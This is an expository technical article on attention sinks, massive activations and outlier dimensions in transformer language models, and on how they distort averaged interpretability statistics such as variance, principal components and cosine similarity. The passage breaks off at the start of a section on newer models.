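# How attention sinks and massive activations bias averaged interpretability statistics

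## What attention sinks and massive activations are

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, one list for each word or piece of a word, and most of these lists are similar in scale. But in most models researchers have examined, the list for the first word of a text contains one or two numbers thousands of times larger than the typical one, and a large share of the model's attention goes to that word, whatever it is. The same sometimes happens at a full stop or a line break. Engineers found this pattern while trying to make models cheaper to run. It also matters for interpretability, the study of what trained models compute internally, because many interpretability methods average over every word of many texts, and a few enormous values can strongly affect an average.

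### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or word pieces), each with a position in the sequence. For each position, the model keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, or coordinates, called the residual stream, which a stack of layers updates. Llama 2 7B, a seven-billion-parameter Meta model that much of this research examines, has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the stream instead of overwriting it. A large number that an early layer writes therefore stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

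Attention carries information between positions. Each attention block contains several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The head compares the query at each position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, giving each key a score. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head outputs the weighted average of the corresponding values. The feed-forward block works on each position separately.

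Most current models normalize a copy of the stream before passing it to either block, which is called pre-norm. For a vector h with d coordinates and length ‖h‖, the common version (RMSNorm) computes √d · h / ‖h‖ and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The block's input therefore depends on the direction of h but not on its length. The stream itself is not normalized, so its values can be any size. Many models also put a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) at the start of every text.

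### Three definitions

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named the attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to run on endless text while keeping only the most recent keys and values in memory, but Llama 2 13B failed once the first few tokens were dropped. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in memory and 5.40 with the first four tokens plus the latest 1,020. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning. Xiao and colleagues attributed the effect to softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one. Even when no token is relevant to a head, its weight has to go somewhere, and the first token is available to every later position.

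An attention sink is a token position that receives a large share of attention regardless of the token's content. There is no standard cutoff for "large". *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used measure, the share of heads whose attention weight on the first token exceeds a threshold. For Llama 3.1 8B, *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94% with a threshold of 0.3, and *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports 46% with a threshold of 0.8. A survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), instead adds up the attention a position receives from all positions and calls the position a sink if its total exceeds the average total by a large factor, for example 1,000. Each position's attention weights sum to one, so the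 average total is one and no total can exceed the number of tokens in the text. A factor of 1,000 therefore can't identify a sink in a text shorter than 1,000 tokens.

A massive activation is a single number in the residual stream, at one position and one coordinate. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, require that its size exceed 100 and be roughly 1,000 times the median size or more. They found very few of them, always in the same coordinates for a given model:

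| Model | Largest value | Median | Coordinates | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | first token; first full stop or line break |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | first token only |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | first token; delimiters; words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations can be larger still, exceeding 15,000 in Llama 2 70B. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) report in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that activations in Google's Gemma 3 overflow float16, a 16-bit number format whose largest value is about 65,500.

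An outlier dimension, which some papers call a "rogue dimension", is a whole coordinate whose values are far larger, or vary far more, than those of other coordinates. Unlike a massive activation, it may be large at every position. Sun, Chen and colleagues checked whether the two overlap using Dettmers and colleagues' 2022 criterion, which requires sizes above 6.0 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the tokens. Llama 2 7B had 10 such coordinates and Llama 2 13B had 25, and none of them carried a massive activation. One vision model they examined has a coordinate that is uniformly large at every position but no massive activations.

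Papers use these names inconsistently. *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a table of the terms used in different papers, at least one of which uses "outlier" for both a coordinate that is moderately large everywhere and a value that is enormous in one place. A sink differs from both because it is defined by attention weights. "Sink position" is a convenient term for a position that carries a massive activation, attracts attention as a sink, or both.

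### How a massive activation makes a sink

In ordinary pre-norm models the massive activation comes first and the sink follows from it. The process begins with a peculiarity of the first position: a token there can attend only to itself. Its attention output comes from its own value vector alone, while later positions average several value vectors, and averaging vectors that point in different directions shortens the result. Peng and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let all value vectors have length one and overlap with a shared direction to a degree α, and let them differ randomly otherwise. With attention weights pᵢ, the expected squared length of the output is

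α² + (1 − α²) · Σ pᵢ².

At the first position, the only attention weight is one, so the sum of squared weights is also one. At later positions, the weights spread across more tokens, which lowers this sum and shrinks the output. In Llama 3.1 8B without BOS, the output of the first attention block has length 0.87 at the first token and 0.59 at token 64.

That gap is modest, but there is causal evidence that it matters. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment by Li and colleagues in which blocking a mid-text token from attending to any earlier token turned it into a sink, but just scaling up its vector did not.

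An early feed-forward block then greatly amplifies the difference. In Llama-type models, this block multiplies two linear functions of its input, after passing one of them through a smooth gate, so its output can grow with the square of the input. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 2 7B a few output coordinates come close to λ(s·h)², where h is the normalized input, s is a fixed direction and λ is an exceptionally large constant. These coordinates share nearly the same s, so they rise together and in fixed proportions. Most tokens overlap little with s unless they come first. In each of the seven models tested, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations in the first position.

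The derivation treats the gate as if it passed its input through unchanged, but Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that this approximation holds in only one of six models. They trace massive activations to a single coordinate of the block's normalized input. In Llama 3.2 1B it is coordinate 894, which was 8.8 for the first token of one random sequence while every other coordinate stayed below 2. When they fed the block random numbers, moving the largest number into coordinate 894 produced massive activations, but moving it into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not. They also prove that as this coordinate grows, the block's output approaches the square of the coordinate times a fixed vector. Both accounts therefore end in quadratic growth along one fixed direction, though they disagree about the gate and about how simple the trigger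 is.

The vector can stay constant even when the first token changes from input to input. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* for Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model that has no BOS token. Its massive activations appear abruptly in layer 7, where the normalization step boosts the first token and the feed-forward block multiplies the effect. From that layer on, the first token's vector points the same way for every input they tried.

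The residual stream carries the values onward. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the middle layers typically add amounts to these coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the values already there. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel these values by adding others of similar size and opposite sign.

Normalization can make the vectors of tokens with massive activations nearly identical, whatever the tokens meant. The four largest values that Sun, Chen and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. These look like two coordinates at two positions, because the ratio within each pair is about 1.7. The second pair is less than a third as large as the first, but normalizing a 4,096-coordinate vector dominated by either pair gives values of about 55 and 33. A coordinate of ordinary size, 0.2, shrinks to 0.004 beside the first pair, so the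 next block receives almost the same vector from both tokens. Chen and colleagues measured the variance of this normalized vector across inputs in Llama 2 7B and got around 0.0001, against about 1 for ordinary tokens. In Mistral 7B, however, they found three visibly different versions of the vector.

A fixed input gives a nearly fixed key, and many heads have learned queries that match it. In Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues report a cosine similarity of about +0.50 between ordinary queries and the sink's key, compared with −0.20 between ordinary queries and ordinary keys. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than average, so the high score comes from the angle between query and key. The first token's values are also short, so a head that puts most of its weight on the sink adds little to the residual stream.

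Sun, Chen and colleagues describe this last step differently, as the sink tokens adding nearly the same bias to the attention output at every position. Both descriptions fit a constant vector with a small norm.

### Where sinks appear

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur at the first position, with or without a BOS token. Delimiters are the next most common place, followed by words with little content of their own. Sun, Canziani and colleagues explain the delimiters in the same way as the first token, which can attend only to itself. In early layers, a full stop or line break attends mostly to itself, so it is nearly as isolated. The survey by Su and colleagues adds the marker tokens [SEP] and [CLS] in BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, and background patches in image models.

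The effect of removing BOS depends on the model. When Peng and colleagues removed it from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of heads with a sink at the first position fell only from 94% to 89%, and the entire drop came from the first two layers. In Mistral 7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to Mistral's training with a sliding attention window, which moves past the first token, so the model never learned to recognize the first position without BOS. They counted sinks only at the first position, so others may have remained elsewhere.

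Barbero and colleagues deliberately produced a similar split in models of 120 million parameters. A model trained without BOS formed sinks in 65% of its heads, on whatever token came first. A model trained with BOS always in first place formed sinks in 91% of its heads, but when BOS was missing, that figure dropped to 0.05% and the model became severely less accurate.

### Whether the two come apart, and what they do

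Sinks and massive activations share positions so regularly that they can look like one phenomenon. To find out, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7B models from scratch, most of them on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time:

| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
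| The same, with input normalization on queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each coordinate | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A learned gate on each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |

In the middle rows, sinks survive while massive activations shrink by a factor of 7 to 40. Training only on late positions has the opposite effect, removing most sinks and increasing the activations tenfold. None of these changes reduces accuracy. Values of 520 and 153 still exceed the threshold of 100 in the 2024 definition, so the activations in those two rows are better described as reduced than eliminated. The evidence that sinks and massive activations are separable still looks solid, but it concerns what training could produce. In the pre-norm models that people download and study, the two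 mostly occur at the same positions.

The best-supported claim about the function of sinks is that they give a single head a way to do nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to BOS, the token with the shortest value vector. Gated models also support this claim, since a head that can switch off its own output has little need of a sink. So does Gu and colleagues' finding that models of up to a billion parameters form no sinks when softmax is replaced by sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to one. Massive activations behave like constants stored in the stream. A model keeps its performance when they are replaced with fixed averages, but not when they are set to zero.

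It is less clear why a model needs so many idle heads. Barbero and colleagues argue that repeated attention blends the vectors at different positions until they are hard to tell apart, and that sinks slow the blending. When they removed BOS from Gemma 7B's prompts, changing one word disturbed the model's other vectors much more. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) proposes instead that sinks and outlier dimensions both work through normalization to control the scale of everything else. It reports that removing normalization eliminates the outliers but harms performance or stability. That result fits poorly with the bounded-function model in the table, which matched the standard one. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including gradient regulation during training, and cites a proof that sinks are necessary for certain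 computations that act only when a trigger appears.

The rival accounts also differ on the effect of context length. In the small models of Barbero and colleagues, sinks were almost absent after training on 128-token contexts and grew stronger as contexts got longer, as the blending argument predicts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that varying the maximum length between 256 and 4,096 tokens made little difference, and that sinks largely disappeared once short contexts no longer counted towards the training loss. They conclude that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words. The experiments differ in model size, amount of training and exactly what they varied, so both results may be right, but no single explanation yet accounts for both.

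## How one position or one coordinate can dominate an average

Suppose a text has 128 tokens, and the residual-stream vectors have length 10 at 127 positions and length 1,000 at the remaining position, a sink. These lengths are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, but a ratio of 100 is realistic. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly that ratio between BOS and the other tokens in Llama 3 8B.

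The 127 ordinary vectors have a total squared norm of 127 × 10² = 12,700. The sink has a squared norm of 1,000² = 1,000,000, which is 98.7% of the total for all 128 vectors. It raises the mean norm from 10 to (127 × 10 + 1,000)/128 = 17.7, although no vector in the text has a norm close to that. It also adds a vector of norm 1,000/128 = 7.8 to the mean activation.

The sink has little effect on statistics that count positions. Researchers often report one such statistic for sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions, called features. A feature's frequency is the share of positions at which it is active. Because the sink is one position in 128, it can change a frequency by at most 0.8 percentage points. That is negligible for a feature active at 30% of positions but matters more for a rare one. A feature active at 0.1% of ordinary positions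 and at every sink would have a measured frequency of 0.9%.

In general, a sink of norm m among T positions makes up 1/T of a count, adds a vector of norm m/T to the mean, and adds about m²/T to the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the ordinary vectors average to nearly zero, the mean is close to the sink's vector divided by T, and the sink adds (m²/T)(1 − 1/T) to the variance. This is almost exactly m²/T unless the text is very short.

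| Statistic | 127 ordinary positions | All 128 positions | Sink's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature frequency | any value | within 0.8 points of it | at most 1/T |
| Mean norm | 10 | 17.7 | m/T |
| Length of the mean vector, if ordinary directions are random | 0.9 | 7.9 | m/T |
| Mean squared norm | 100 | 7,912 | m²/T |
| Median norm | 10 | 10 | none |

A sink ten times longer would leave the first row unchanged and multiply the sink's part of the mean squared norm by 100. Models differ by far more than tenfold. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recent open models on the same texts and found largest activations ranging from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma 3 27B. Twenty of the 24 met the 2024 definition of a massive activation. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their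 many feed-forward blocks, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size. If ordinary norms were equal, that would cut the sink's variance by a factor of roughly 200 to 550. But ordinary norms also differ between models, and the distortion depends on the ratio of the sink's norm to them, so a raw peak can't show how distorted an average will be.

A real model behaves much like the example. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activations vary most around their mean. In layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, with texts of up to 128 tokens, PC1 accounted for 99.7% of the variance. When they dropped the 0.8% of activations with the largest norms, or about one position per 128, PC1's share fell to 2.9%.

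*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found the same contrast between models. In those with very large middle-layer activations, one or two components covered 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while other models needed hundreds. It places Llama 3 8B in the second group, with activations never above about 40. This is surprising because nearly every token in that model's vocabulary produces a massive activation when it comes first. The most likely explanation is that the sample contained few or no first positions, in which case the model's group depended on which positions were sampled.

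### Why ordinary vectors cancel and the sink does not

The length of a mean vector can't exceed the vectors' average length, and it is much smaller when the vectors point in different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where individual vectors had similar lengths across datasets, but the lengths of their means differed widely because the vectors were more closely aligned in some datasets than in others.

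Suppose the 127 ordinary vectors in the example point in random directions. The squared length of their sum is then about 12,700, the sum of their squared lengths, because the cross terms average to zero. The sum is therefore about 113 long, and after dividing by 128, their contribution to the average is about 0.88. The sink's contribution of 7.8 is about nine times larger, even though the ordinary vectors' lengths add up to more (1,270 against 1,000).

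Collecting more text makes this problem worse, because averaging shrinks the random part of the mean but not the sink's nearly constant part. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured the largest activation in Llama 2 7B over 100 sequences and found a mean of 2,556.8 and a standard deviation of 141. In Llama 2 13B, the mean was −1,277.5 and the standard deviation was 14.6, about 1% of the mean's size. Over 100 texts like the one in the example, the random part of the mean shrinks to 0.09, while the sink's part stays at 7.8.

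Real ordinary vectors are not random and usually share some common direction, which averaging does not remove either, but they would need an average cosine similarity of about 0.62 with one another to match the sink in the example. The sink's constancy can also help when a researcher subtracts one mean from another, because the sink's part cancels if sinks make up the same share of positions in both.

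### What text length does

If ordinary vectors have norm r and no common direction, the sink's share of the variance is

m² / (m² + T·r²).

In the example, the sink's share is 98.7% at 128 tokens, 91% at 1,024 and 55% at 8,192. The sink and all the other positions contribute equally when T = (m/r)², here 10,000 tokens. The mean norm approaches its ordinary value much sooner. It is about double that value when T is near m/r, or 100 tokens, and only 10% too high by 1,024 tokens. A text long enough to give a reasonable mean may therefore be far too short to give a reasonable variance. If m/r were 1,000 instead of 100, the sink and the other positions would contribute equally to the variance at a million tokens.

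The formula also implies that the odds, meaning the sink's variance divided by the rest of the variance, fall in proportion to 1/T. Delisle and Tan's results for Pythia-160M, a small open model, provide a test. PC1 held 87.6% of the variance in 128-token texts, 66.6% in 512-token texts and 33.0% in 2,049-token texts, which correspond to odds of 7.1, 2.0 and 0.49. Each step makes the text about four times longer, so the odds should fall by a factor of about four. They fall by factors of 3.5 and 4.1. The match isn't perfect, partly because PC1 also contains some ordinary variation and partly because the longest texts were several documents joined together.

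PC1's share depends on the actual length of the texts, not the maximum length a researcher sets. When Delisle and Tan raised the cap from 128 to 512 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, PC1's share fell only from 96.6% to 95.5%. Most of their Wikipedia passages were short, so the higher cap increased the total number of tokens by only 36%. The odds fell by a factor of 1.35, almost exactly as the rule predicts. If the same rule held up to 4,096 tokens, PC1's share in this model would be around 35%. This extrapolation suggests that short texts can account for much of a high reported share.

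For the same reason, sinks get more weight in many short texts than in a few long ones. Splitting 8,192 tokens into 64 texts of 128 tokens produces 64 first positions, and their sinks supply 98.7% of the variance in the example. Keeping the tokens in one text produces a single first position, whose sink supplies 55%. The share of all positions that are sinks should replace 1/T.

That share can fall more slowly than 1/T if a model also forms sinks at full stops or common words. In Pythia-160M, leaving out the first position lowered PC1's share only from 87.6% to 80.0% at 128 tokens, which means that much of the excess variance came from other positions. PC1's share still fell with longer texts, to 55.0% at 512 tokens. Something similar probably happens in Mixtral 8x7B, where Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations mostly in the early part of 4,096-token texts.

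### Limiting the influence of one position

A median depends on the order of the values, so making the largest value larger doesn't change it. In the example the median norm is 10, and it would still be 10 if the sink's norm were a million. Similarly, taking the median of each coordinate separately gives an estimate of the typical activation vector that sinks don't distort much, as long as they occupy well under half the positions.

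Per-token normalization rescales every vector to the same length before averaging. The sink, as one of 128 tokens, then supplies 0.8% of the total squared norm instead of 98.7%. Means and variances are now subject to the same 1/T limit as counts. A model's final normalization has a similar effect. In Pythia-160M, Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 64% of the variance just before that step and 6% just after it.

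However, the order of mean subtraction and normalization matters. The mean in the example has a component of 7.8 units in the sink's direction, so subtracting it first shifts every ordinary vector 7.8 units the opposite way. This raises the average cosine similarity between ordinary vectors from zero to about 0.38. Normalizing afterwards shrinks the sink vector but does not undo this increase. Normalizing first, or computing the mean without the sink, avoids the problem.

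Clipping extreme values has a similar weakness, because a large sink inflates the standard deviation that sets the limit. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) clips the five most variable coordinates to within three standard deviations of the mean. The variance there was only moderately concentrated before clipping, with about 9% in the largest coordinate on average and 19% in the top five. But if the much larger sink in the example lies along one coordinate, that coordinate's standard deviation is 88, and clipping only reduces the sink from 1,000 to about 270. The sink would still supply roughly 85% of the total squared norm.

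### When the outlier is a coordinate

An outlier dimension can dominate the same statistics even when no position is unusual. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) reports a case from XLNet, an older language model whose vectors have 768 coordinates. In its final layer, coordinate 667 averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Coordinate 667 contributes at least 180² = 32,400 to the average squared norm, and the other 767 together contribute about 460. Coordinate 667 therefore supplies about 98.6% of the total, nearly the same share as the sink in the example.

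Masking positions can't remove the large value in coordinate 667, because every remaining position has the same value there. Longer texts don't dilute it, and the coordinate's median is as large as its mean. Normalizing each vector to length one doesn't help either, because coordinate 667 would still be about 0.99.

Timkey and van Schijndel distinguish two ways a large coordinate can distort an average. If its value is large but constant, it shifts the mean and makes all vectors look alike but adds nothing to the variance, so subtracting the mean removes it. If its value averages zero but varies greatly, subtracting the mean does not help, and the usual remedy is to standardize, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The outlier dimensions they found had both problems, with means far from zero and unusually high variance.

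| Step | Sink at one position | Large, constant coordinate | Highly variable coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the position | removes it | no effect | almost no effect |
| Use longer texts | shrinks it | no effect | no effect |
| Normalize each vector | limits it to one vote in T | little effect | little effect |
| Subtract the mean | little effect | removes it | no effect |
| Standardize each coordinate | equalizes variance, but the sink stays extreme | removes it | removes the excess variance |

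Standardizing, the last entry for sinks, stops the sink's coordinate from having more variance than any other. In that coordinate, though, the sink in the example would still be 11 standard deviations from the mean, and the ordinary positions would be squeezed together near zero.

Coordinate outliers are also common in newer models. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) reports between 4 and 38 of them, out of several thousand coordinates, in the last layer of each of eight models. Most were not outliers in earlier layers. The researchers used 50,000 text fragments and counted a coordinate as an outlier only if its median value across fragments was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer, so a handful of sinks could not make a coordinate qualify.

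The mean activation is much more concentrated in a few coordinates in some models than in others. In *Centered Ablation* (2026), its ten largest coordinates accounted for 13% of its squared length in Llama 3.1 8B, 35% in Qwen2.5-7B and 88% in Gemma 2 9B.

### Biased, or an answer to another question

The mean norm of 17.7 in the example is correct as an average over all 128 positions, and it misleads only readers who take it for the length of a typical vector. A statistic is biased when it systematically misses the quantity it is supposed to estimate. For instance, PC1's share of 87.6% in Pythia-160M is correct for 128-token texts but badly biased as an estimate for 2,049-token texts.

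Researchers sometimes need the extreme values. Chen, Tian and colleagues study activations because engineers store them in low-precision formats, where the largest value can set the scale for all the others, so their statistics should include the sink.

The sink is also a real part of the model, though models vary in how much they depend on its large activations. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* set massive activations to zero in a wide range of models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.1 to 8,977 in Llama 2 7B and from 6.9 to 172 in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 5.49 to 5.52 in Gemma 3 12B, and it did not change in OPT-6.7B. Leaving a sink out of a statistic is a much milder step, since the model still runs with the sink in place.

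How much an outlier dimension dominates an average is a poor guide to how much the model needs it. When Macocco and colleagues set the outlier dimensions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to zero, next-token accuracy fell from 49.9% to 32.2%, apparently because these dimensions help the model predict common words. The outliers in OPT-13B were more extreme, averaging 29 standard deviations from the mean against 9 in Qwen, but zeroing them lowered accuracy only from 42.7% to 42.5%.

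## Average cosine similarity between word representations

The earliest well-documented case in this field of a few large values distorting an average dates from 2019 and involves cosine similarity, the usual way to compare the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

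*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured the average cosine similarity between representations of randomly chosen words from different sentences in GPT-2, BERT and ELMo, an older non-transformer model. Vectors with random directions would average about zero. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer, where the vectors for almost any two words pointed in nearly the same direction. Ethayarajh concluded that the vectors occupy a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy.

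Ethayarajh also measured the cosine similarity between the same word's vectors in different sentences, subtracting the average for random pairs to correct for the cone. In GPT-2's last layer, the difference was almost zero. Two uses of one word seemed hardly more similar than two unrelated words, which made the vectors look extremely sensitive to context.

### Splitting the score by coordinate

For two vectors u and v with d coordinates,

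cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Coordinate i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) to the cosine similarity between u and v. Averaging this over many random pairs gives the coordinate's contribution to the average cosine, and these contributions sum to that average. If the cone were a property of the whole space, all coordinates would contribute about equally.

Timkey and van Schijndel computed the contributions in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and XLNet, which all have 768 coordinates. They used 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia, in inputs of 128 tokens. For comparison they included Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector. They then removed the top coordinates, recomputed the cosines and squared the correlation between the old and new scores (r²). A low r² means that different pairs now count as similar. The table shows the layer with the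 highest average cosine in each transformer:

| Model | Average cosine | Share from top coordinate | Share from top three | r² without top coordinate | r² without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
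| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% | 30% | 0.99 | 0.95 |

In BERT, one coordinate both raises the average and determines which pairs look similar. GPT-2's top coordinate accounts for most of the average, but removing it changes the ranking of pairs much less, which suggests it is large and fairly constant. The next two coordinates contribute much more of the variation.

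Timkey and van Schijndel also reran Ethayarajh's analysis without the top five coordinates of each layer. The average cosine was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model, and two uses of the same word were consistently more alike than two random words. Both findings about GPT-2's last layer therefore depended on a few coordinates.

Subtracting the random-pair average could not fix the problem. Suppose a constant coordinate makes up a fraction c of every vector's squared length, and the remaining coordinates have cosine s. The full cosine is then

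c + (1 − c)s.

Subtracting the average cosine of random pairs cancels the added c, but differences between pairs are still multiplied by 1 − c. In GPT-2's last layer, the top three coordinates contribute about 0.86 to the average cosine. If those coordinates were constant, c would be about 0.86, and a difference of 0.5 between same-word pairs and random pairs in the remaining coordinates would be measured as only about 0.07.

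*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) raises a more general objection to the narrow cone interpretation. The average cosine approaches 1 whenever the mean vector is far from zero, and is zero for centred data of any shape, so it reveals little about how the vectors spread around their mean. Some later work uses singular values instead. However, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) found anisotropy in models of other kinds of data and even in untrained layers, and suggests that self-attention may produce it. Outlier dimensions explain most of the high averages in the four models above, but may not explain all anisotropy.

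### Why the first position matters less here

Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so a sink can't outweigh other positions the way it does in a variance. In 128-token texts, only about 1.6% of random pairs include a first position.

Timkey and van Schijndel found that the outlier dimensions often take distinctive values at the first token and at full stops. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine above 0.99. A very large shared coordinate would explain this, since *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves that the cosine of two vectors tends to 1 as a coordinate they share grows. But pairs of tokens at other positions averaged 0.62 in GPT-2 and 0.56 in RoBERTa, so masking the first position would have left the average high.

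Euclidean distance, which unlike cosine similarity depends on vector length, was much more sensitive to removing a few coordinates. In layer 8 of GPT-2, cosines computed without the top three coordinates still explained 80% of the variation in the full cosines, but Euclidean distances computed without the three most variable coordinates explained only 0.7% of the variation in the full distances. This is likely because the massive activation at the first token puts a few pairs very far apart. This fits Delisle and Tan's finding that 97% of the variance in a middle layer of GPT-2 lies along the first principal component.

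### Standardizing, and agreement with human judgments

To test whether removing coordinates improves the similarity scores, Timkey and van Schijndel compared the new scores with human ratings of how similar or related two words are. They used 4,577 word pairs from four datasets and represented each word by its average vector over 200 to 500 sentences. Bommasani and colleagues had earlier found that scores from the final layers of the same four transformers had little or no correlation with such ratings, which made it seem that those layers no longer represented the words' meanings.

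Timkey and van Schijndel's most successful correction was to standardize each coordinate, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This improved agreement with the human ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. The last layers then matched the ratings about as well as the middle ones or better, so their apparent loss of meaning came mostly from the similarity score.

The alternatives were less reliable:

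- Subtracting the mean alone helped most models but not the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also vary a great deal.
- Replacing each value with its rank among the vector's coordinates helped in every layer, though often less than standardizing.
- Subtracting the mean and removing the top seven principal components generally worked, but agreement stayed poor in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, removing only one component worked better.

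This is good evidence that the original scores were biased as measures of word meaning, but weaker evidence about context, because averaging over hundreds of sentences removes most of what is specific to each one.

### Whether the model needs these coordinates

A similarity score dominated by one coordinate might still be reasonable if the model also relied mainly on that coordinate. To test this, Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in one of the last four layers and measured how much the model's word probabilities changed, using KL divergence averaged over 10,000 predictions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominated the cosine had almost no effect. The mismatch between a coordinate's share of the cosine and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. They also note that zeroing an outlier coordinate often changed predictions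 more than zeroing an ordinary one, but by far less than its share of the cosine would suggest.

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports much more damage in BERT. Setting coordinates 308 and 381 to zero in every layer of fine-tuned models reduced accuracy at judging whether one sentence implies another from 84.5% to 58.4%. Zeroing two random coordinates made no difference.

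The two results are compatible. Zeroing a coordinate throughout the network is a much larger intervention than zeroing it once near the end, where few later layers can use it. Puccetti and colleagues also counted a coordinate as an outlier only if removing it was at least five times as damaging as usual. Large coordinates whose removal is harmless, like XLNet's, would not have met that definition.

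Puccetti and colleagues also found that the values in these coordinates track how often a word occurs in the training text. When they zeroed the coordinates, BERT's strong attention to special tokens and punctuation disappeared, which links these outliers to attention sinks. To test whether word frequency causes the outliers, they trained small BERT models from scratch. In a model trained on ordinary text, removing the worst outlier lowered accuracy by 12.7 percentage points. In a model trained on text with many frequent words replaced by rare ones, the drop was only 2.4 points. That model was less accurate to begin with, but they acknowledge that this may explain part of the difference.

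Removing the outlier dimensions made BERT predict frequent words more often, but Macocco and colleagues found that it made most of the newer models they tested predict them less often. In Pythia-12B, 36 outlier dimensions contribute about as much to the scores of the words they favour, such as "the", as the other 5,084 dimensions combined. They raise the scores of these words in nearly every context, so the other dimensions have to outweigh them when a rarer word fits better.

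Individual outlier dimensions can also carry information about a task. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) replaced BERT's classifier on a question-answering task with a threshold on one dimension. Using the fifth-largest outlier dimension lowered performance by only 0.56%, while using the largest lowered it by 22%.

Even when computing a statistic, deleting an outlier dimension can remove useful information. Word frequency may be a nuisance when comparing meanings, but it is relevant when comparing what a model is about to predict. Standardizing is the safer default because it keeps the coordinate's variation while limiting its weight.

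### Tests on newer models

There appears to be no published repeat of the full test, with word pairs, per-coordinate contributions and the check against model behaviour, on the large language models of 2025 and 2026. The closest is by Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, who compared whole sentences using vectors from 19 models. Some are plain language models, and others had extra training to produce vectors suited to cosine comparison. A few show the range:

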